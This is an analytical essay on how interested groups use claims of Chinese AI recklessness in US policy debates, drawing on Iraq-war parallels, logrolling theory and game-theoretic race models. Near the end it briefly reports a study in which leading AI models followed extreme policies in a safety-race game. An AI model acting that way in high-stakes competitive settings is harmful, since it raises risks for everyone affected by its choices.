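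A claim can also seem to have a second source when it is attributed to an ally. According to Kaufmann, before President Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, a White House aide asked a CIA expert to approve the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The expert said the story was not credible. The aide then asked whether the speech could attribute it to British intelligence, and the expert pointed out that the CIA had told the British of its doubts. He finally agreed that the British had reported it at one time, and the audience heard what sounded like confirmation from an allied government.

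Critics of the China argument can mislead readers in the same way. Much of Transformer's article is based on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper on technology companies and the race with China, which Rendall and colleagues also cite. The three are therefore not separate investigations.

### Privileged access to information

Someone who controls the evidence can report it selectively with little fear of contradiction. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war with Iraq, the Bush administration released part of a secret intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were not meant for nuclear weapons. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion.

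Some of the evidence came from an interested party. The US government paid the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's overthrow, for information from defectors. According to Kaufmann, at least two of the administration's main claims came from defectors, although CIA and Pentagon analysts repeatedly warned that such sources were unreliable.

Privileged access also gives a speaker authority. When international inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, Vice-President Dick Cheney said they had consistently underestimated Hussein. Kaufmann thinks the inspectors' record was better than that of their more alarmist critics. But in a December 2002 poll, Americans said they would trust the administration over the inspectors by 52 per cent to 36.

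The White House has less of a monopoly on information about Chinese AI, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models. But it has intelligence reports that outsiders can't read, and American laboratories have records of who misuses their systems. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude, some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check. The report may be accurate, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the detail, but readers mostly had to trust a company that was asking for tighter controls on China at the time.

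Sam Altman's account of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was an extreme case, because he gave it to intelligence officers, who should have had better access to secrets than he did. A listener in their position can ask whether the speaker would also have reported reassuring information. If not, his alarm is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Alliances that need the same threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asks why great powers have so often expanded until they damaged themselves. He blames alliances of groups with narrow interests, such as industries, armed services and government departments. No group is strong enough to get its own programme alone, so they "logroll", each supporting the others' programmes in return for support for its own. To justify the whole package, they tell the public that national survival depends on it.

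Germany before 1914 is one of Snyder's main cases. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, while landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia. Together these programmes made Germany at least two enemies, and Germans heard that hostile powers were encircling them. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, stresses that the combined ideology was harsher than any single group had wanted. Snyder adds that the people who promoted such stories often came to believe them, which made it hard for them to change course.

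Americans who invoke China in debates about AI also want different things.

| Group | What it wants | What its audience has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates of chip controls, including Anthropic | Fewer advanced chips for China | China would catch up if it could buy them |
| Chip companies such as Nvidia | More sales abroad | Chinese chips will spread if American ones are unavailable |
| Platforms and technology investors | Lighter rules at home | Rules would slow American developers enough for China to pass them |
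| Defence contractors | More military spending on AI | China's armed forces are adopting AI quickly |

All four need China to be a formidable rival, so none gains much by telling the public that the others exaggerate. Suppose that the first, third and fourth beliefs each have a 70 per cent chance of being true and are independent. The chance that all three are true is then only about a third, but an audience that hears each from a different expert may accept all three. The beliefs are in fact related, so the chance would be higher, though still below 70 per cent.

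None of the four groups needs the claim that China is reckless. The platforms and investors come closest to needing it, because it lets them present lighter rules as the safer choice. The claim can spread anyway, since it fits the general picture of China and the other groups have no reason to object to it.

Two of the beliefs that Snyder found in his cases have close parallels in AI. One is that gains accumulate, so a small loss now leads to a collapse later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a similar "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to automate AI research could turn even a small lead into an unbeatable one. (Andrea Miotti, a co-author, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.) If that doctrine is right, almost any programme that speeds up American AI becomes a matter of survival. The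 other belief is in the "paper tiger", an enemy who is implacable but will give way if threatened. Someone comes close to holding this belief if they say both that China will stop at nothing to win and that it will submit once America is far enough ahead.

The theory fits AI imperfectly. Snyder was explaining wars and conquests, and American AI companies are not seeking conquest. They also publicly oppose each other over chip exports, which is the opposite of logrolling. The theory also applies to China, where the armed forces and state-backed chipmakers have their own reasons to exaggerate the American threat.

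### Why open debate may not correct the error

Political scientists have often argued that democracies are good at rejecting bad arguments for war. Voters suffer the consequences of a mistaken war, so they have reason to examine the case for it, and the press, independent experts and the opposition help them. Snyder thought democracies should at least correct such mistakes quickly after a bad experience. In a study of Iraq, Kaufmann explains why this "marketplace of ideas" can fail.

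Kaufmann's main explanation is that leaders can change the question. For years, Americans debated whether the United States could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. In 2002 the Bush administration asked instead whether Hussein could be deterred from attacking Americans. Many people who had supported containment had no settled view on that, and they divided over the new question. He notes that this technique can work even on people who see it happening, because once they agree that the new question matters more, they have to vote on it.

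In a 2025 Gallup survey for SCSP, Eric Schmidt's project on competition with China, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. An opponent of testing dangerous AI models before release will struggle to win on that question, but may do better by changing it to whether America should beat China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

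The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to keep state AI laws shows that she was exaggerating. Senator Ted Cruz had tried to make the question about beating China, but his colleagues already had settled views about children, consumers and their own states' powers. This fits Kaufmann's view that changing the question is easier in foreign policy, where most people have no settled views. Most people are similarly unfamiliar with whether Chinese laboratories are careful.

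A politician who says that a foreign rival may not be so bad risks looking weak. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and Kaufmann found that none of them questioned the administration's claims about Saddam Hussein's intentions. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

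The press did little to counter inflated claims about Iraq in 2003. Kaufmann cites a study of 393 sources quoted in television news about Iraq over two weeks that winter. More than half were American officials, and only 4 per cent were sceptical Americans. When experts objected in public, other experts, often from committed think tanks, contradicted them and seemed to have equal authority.

*Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offered competing explanations of the failure. In a 2007 article, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argued that leading Democrats had already accepted the "war on terror" as the way to understand the September 2001 attacks, which left them few acceptable grounds for opposing the Iraq war. If they are right, more facts about Iraq would not have helped much. The same may apply to American politicians who have already accepted that AI is a race.

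Kaufmann studied only one case, which he said could not show how common such failures are. The AI debate also has no real equivalent to the shock of September 2001, since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 alarmed Washington but caused no deaths.

### When competing interests bring out the truth

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave a more hopeful account in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Advocates in their model can withhold facts but cannot forge them. A sophisticated listener may need no other source if she knows what an advocate wants and what he could have shown her. She assumes that anything he withholds is bad for his case, so he does better to reveal everything except the very worst, which she can infer from his silence.

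Most listeners are not so careful. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between advocates can make up for this if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In the example of the ten reports, a second advocate who wants the listener reassured would present the other five. The listener would then return to 50 per cent without thinking about selection. Courts work partly on this principle.

The debate over chip exports comes fairly close to these conditions. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagrees, accepting controls on the most advanced chips but wanting the world to build AI on American technology. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed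 stronger controls. Anthropic gains by publicising chip smuggling, while Nvidia gains by publicising Chinese chipmakers' progress, which the controls may have encouraged. Congress has therefore heard a good deal of evidence from both sides.

The conditions are much worse for the claim that China is reckless. Nvidia could say that Chinese laboratories are careful, and would gain a little if people believed it. But its case rests mainly on market share and on what China can build for itself, and a company already accused of helping a rival has little to gain by vouching for that rival's caution. Platforms that want lighter rules would be worse off if people thought China was careful. Anthropic wants safety rules, so evidence that China tests its models could help it answer the charge that testing means losing the race. But it also wants chip controls, which are easier to defend if people fear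 China.

Those with the clearest interest in publicising Chinese caution are therefore small organisations such as Concordia AI, along with Chinese officials, whom few Americans trust. The Cato Institute chapter suggests why this imbalance lasts. Groups form to oppose a policy when it does serious harm to particular people or companies. Chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars, and the ban on state laws threatened musicians, parents and attorneys general, all of whom organised. If Americans wrongly believe that China is reckless, everybody faces a slightly higher chance of disaster, and nobody has a special reason to pay lobbyists to prevent it.

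Chinese laboratories know most about their own caution and could publish more of it. Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical listener would conclude from their silence that they have little to show. That suspicion is reasonable, but it assumes that disclosure has few drawbacks for the laboratories and that they care what Americans think. A company that publishes tests of whether its models can help make biological weapons also shows competitors and the officials who write export controls what those models can do.

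### What researchers have found

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim (April 2026 version), is the most direct study of interested advocacy about Chinese AI. It traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, follows the argument from 2017 through advertisements, industry papers, essays and congressional testimony, and examines it alongside contracts, donations and appointments.

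It finds that the same story of a race with China supported opposite policies under two presidents. Biden's officials, who were close to researchers and companies that expected AGI soon, used the race to justify keeping chips from China. Trump's advisers had closer ties to investors. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had worked at Scale AI, and David Sacks had invested in several technology companies. They used the race to justify lighter rules and selling American technology as widely as possible. If belief in the race can support either policy, something else must have decided between them. It may have been the advisers' ties, or it may have been that many of Trump's advisers sincerely doubted that AGI was near, which makes denying chips to China less urgent.

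The article also describes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who warned in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well be sincere, since he has backed his forecast with money, but he now gains if other people believe it.

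Tracing statements this way shows who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not how many people believed it or what officials would have done without it. In a review of the wider literature, He and Heeks concluded that the "AI cold war" story comes largely from state actors and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. If so, companies may have adopted the government's language as much as they shaped it. Abiri thinks the companies' 2025 submissions show how thoroughly industry has adopted a national security framing. That evidence is consistent with companies influencing the government or the government influencing them.

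The article's writers had their own commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race a dangerous fiction, and Hashim edits Transformer. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Lu was a resident journalist. However, the article lists Coefficient Giving among those that shaped Biden's policy towards China, which writers who were only serving their funder would probably have left out.

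Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She classified the 21 witnesses and looked for recurring themes in about 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and they sometimes portrayed other approaches to governing AI as unworkable or even "anti-American". Milgrom and Roberts's argument requires an opposing advocate, and a senator at such a hearing is unlikely to hear one. But Leach covered only one subcommittee, before DeepSeek's rise, and did not measure whether any senator's views changed. She also writes as a critic of the industry who doubts that general-purpose AI is worthwhile, and another reader might have found different themes in the same transcripts.

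An experiment could separate cause from coincidence. The closest well-known one is by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. Everyone read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, others a warning about the race's dangers, and others an appeal to common humanity. The nationalist argument made little difference, but the warning reduced support for more spending on military AI.

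Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about safety rules, and because every respondent read about China, they could not show the effect of mentioning it. A direct test would tell a random half of respondents that China might not require safety testing, then ask everyone whether the US government should. No widely cited study has done this, so claims that the China argument turns the public against regulation are guesswork. Even a good survey might miss the people who matter most, since a few telephone calls were enough to persuade Trump to postpone his order in May 2026.

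American advocacy may also affect what Chinese people believe about the United States. Samm Sacks of New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark from someone with an interest in American restraint. But if it is typical, Americans who call China reckless for their own purposes may be weakening the people there who are trying to make it more careful.

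## Whether a reckless rival is a reason to regulate less

Even if Chinese laboratories would release a dangerous model with hardly any testing, it does not follow that the United States should have fewer safety rules, though American politicians and investors have used that fear to oppose them. A reckless driver is normally a reason for other drivers to take more care. Loosening safety rules to get ahead of China helps only if the world is safer with China behind.

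An advocate who cites Chinese recklessness as a reason to deregulate must also show that safety rules slow American companies appreciably, that the lead gained by dropping them would last, and that this lead would provide more safety than the rules. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes all three claims in "Mutually Assured Deregulation". He asks whether trading rules for speed would make either country safer and leaves aside whether the race is real, so his case does not depend on China being careful.

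### The cost of rules in time

Abiri's best evidence that rules don't have to slow companies comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before Congress reformed the process in 1992, and 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. A British financial regulator cut approval times by 40 per cent for firms that first tested products under its supervision. A company can plan around a fixed procedure more easily than around officials who intervene without warning, as the White House did when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos.

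But these examples compare good regulation with slower regulation. A drug company would reach the market even sooner if it needed no approval. Abiri accepts that bad rules cause delay, and he reports that Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment in China. Nothing he cites measures how much a safety rule would slow a leading American AI developer.

The answer should depend on the rule. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a six-month licensing process could use up most of the lead. The voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order lasts up to 30 days, and a company can keep working on its next model during the review. Publishing a safety plan, as California requires, should take even less time.

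### How long a lead lasts

Abiri thinks AI spreads too quickly for anyone to stay ahead. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the cost of running a model falls fast. In 2024 American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment and Chinese ones $9.3 billion. The United States also had about ten times as much AI computing power. Yet between January 2024 and February 2025 the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

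His figures stop in February 2025, and a small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months. Chinese companies do copy American advances, but American companies have usually made new ones by then, so their lead can last for years. However, this does not show that light regulation produced the lead. Quick copying would also help the United States if it fell a few months behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects copying to stop working eventually. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that once AI systems do most AI research, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year's lead were decisive. So they disagree mainly about whether such an acceleration will happen, and past leads can't yet settle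 that question.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also gives the best argument for why a safety-minded person would want to go faster. He thinks the leader may have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it controllable. A country with a two-year lead could give up part of it to do this, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin. He thinks a treaty would probably collapse, because each country would fear that the other was about to break out. A rival that took fewer precautions would reduce the leader's margin, so on this view Chinese recklessness is a reason to hurry.

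Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the US government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. They also doubt that China would wait for the United States to finish, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

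Abiri adds that a careful winner could soon lose control of its model to thieves or careless users. He wrongly gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example of leaked weights. Meta published those weights itself, and the leak was of an earlier Llama model. But Aschenbrenner shares the worry, saying China could steal American algorithms or finished models unless laboratories improve their security very soon. A law requiring that security would itself be a safety rule.

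Suppose, for illustration, that a company saves a month by skipping a test, and competitors copy half the gain before the critical moment, which leaves half a month. If there is an even chance that the company's leaders will then use that time for safety work, the expected gain is a quarter of a month of safety work. To justify skipping the test, a month of safety work would have to be worth four times as much later as it is now.

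A lead over China might be more useful for safety work later, since researchers can learn more about dangerous systems once they have one to study. But a law requiring companies to slow down then would make them more likely to use their lead for that work. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports rules that take effect later more than it supports having no rules.

### A two-player game

Game theory helps separate fear of China from fear of an accident. Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back, and we use these numbers to rate how good each outcome is for the United States.

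| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then on average holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. If the true figure is 60 per cent, the United States should hold back, because holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.2. If advocates convince it that the figure is 40 per cent, it will race, because racing then seems to be worth 1.8 and holding back 1.6.

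Now suppose racing together risks a shared catastrophe, so the payoff when both countries race falls from 1 to −2. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 from racing and 4 from holding back. If China races, it gets −2 from racing and 0 from holding back. The United States should therefore hold back whatever China does, and exaggerating China's recklessness cannot change that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

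A fairly small risk can produce the −2. If racing together is worth 1 without a catastrophe and −29 with one, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe makes the average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−29), or −2. Any risk above about one in thirty makes racing together worse than losing.

However, the example assumes that China racing alone would cause no catastrophe, which is odd if China is reckless. If China had a 5 per cent chance of causing one by itself, losing would be worth −1.45, still better than the −2 from racing. At 10 per cent, losing would be worth −2.9, and racing would become the better response to a China that races. With these numbers, the United States should hold back against a racing China only if joining in would raise the risk by at least about three percentage points. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race although they expect a loss, because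 coming second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, since they do not change those payoffs.

The game also assumes that Americans like mutual restraint better than winning alone. Swapping the 4 and the 3 gives the opposite preference.

| What the US prefers | Racing together is worth 1 | Racing together is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint to winning alone | Hold back if China is over 50% likely to | Always hold back |
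| Winning alone to mutual restraint | Always race | Hold back unless China is over 67% likely to |

Fear of China pushes the United States towards racing in only one of these four cases. If the United States would rather win alone and racing together is worth −2, fear has the reverse effect, because racing pays only against a rival who will probably give way. If racing together is worth 1, a country that would rather win alone should race even against a careful China, so it does not need the recklessness claim to decide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute that last view to supporters of a race and reject it. (Both are also co-authors of Rendall's paper.)

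In game theory, this is called a prisoner's dilemma, the original game is a stag hunt, and the one in which fear encourages restraint is chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on such games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A dispute about testing rules may therefore be a different game from a dispute about who builds AGI first. A 30-day test is also much less restrictive than holding back altogether, so someone can support it and still think the United States should race.

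### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which teams can be more or less cautious. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, there is a 40 per cent chance that its AI works as intended and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a competitor succeeds, so at an enmity of 1 a competitor's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

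When teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader succeed. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until the leader reaches 0.4. To win from there, the follower would have to go down to 0.2, which is worth no more to it than a 40 per cent chance of getting 0.5, so it stops. With the leader's safety level at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

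This supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, because doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, but doubling enmity halves it. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk with two teams falls from 67 per cent at an enmity of 1 to 42 per cent at 0.5. In the worked example, the follower's enmity sets the limit, so American hostility would do harm mainly by making China more hostile.

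In this model, a lead allows a team to be safer only if it comes from greater capability. Better chips or researchers provide such a lead, and faster permits for power lines might too. A team that gets ahead by skipping tests has already given up the safety that its lead was supposed to make possible.

In the model, every team sees the same danger and cares about it equally, so no team is reckless. If the follower in the example took no precautions, the leader would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to stay ahead, and it should, because the follower's victory would mean certain disaster. A reckless rival close behind can therefore be a good reason to accept more risk. It is an equally good reason to slow that rival down, since any increase in the lead would let the leader raise its safety by the same amount.

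Armstrong and his colleagues also assume that the first powerful AI decides the contest, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no treaty or inspector can restrain anyone. They exclude enmity levels above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a competitor's success. They present the model as simple, and its percentages are not forecasts.

### How the belief can make itself true

Suppose China has the same payoffs as the United States in the first game, and each country thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back. Then both hold back. If American confidence falls to 40 per cent, the United States races. Once Chinese officials see this, they race too, because racing would now get them 1 and holding back would get them 0. Americans can then cite Chinese racing as proof that they were right, although China would have held back if the United States had.

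The same thing can happen with safety levels if each laboratory cuts its tests because it expects the other to. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so the United States should not treat *p* as fixed when deciding what to do.

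There is evidence for parts of this spiral. OpenAI warned that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor was less careful, which shows that people plan around a rival's expected misconduct. Sometimes they act on a false belief about it, as the Soviet bioweapons scientists did when they believed Americans were cheating.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to the pressure to cut corners, in which two companies repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development. Each earns 1 in a round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Unsafe choices add to a company's risk of losing everything at the end, so both do better by staying safe if the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent.

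The main result was that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. If governments behave similarly, a larger American lead might make the United States more careful and China less careful. But in the game, only the company that cut corners could lose its earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could also hurt a careful country. AI models cannot easily stand in for the human players either, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading models followed extreme policies in the same game.

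The evidence that American talk has changed Chinese safety practice is much thinner. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, and he cites scholars who think competition influenced such choices. But Beijing kept its security assessments and has since added more binding rules, even as American officials talked constantly about dominance. Outsiders do not know whether any Chinese laboratory has dropped a test because it expected American laboratories to do the same.
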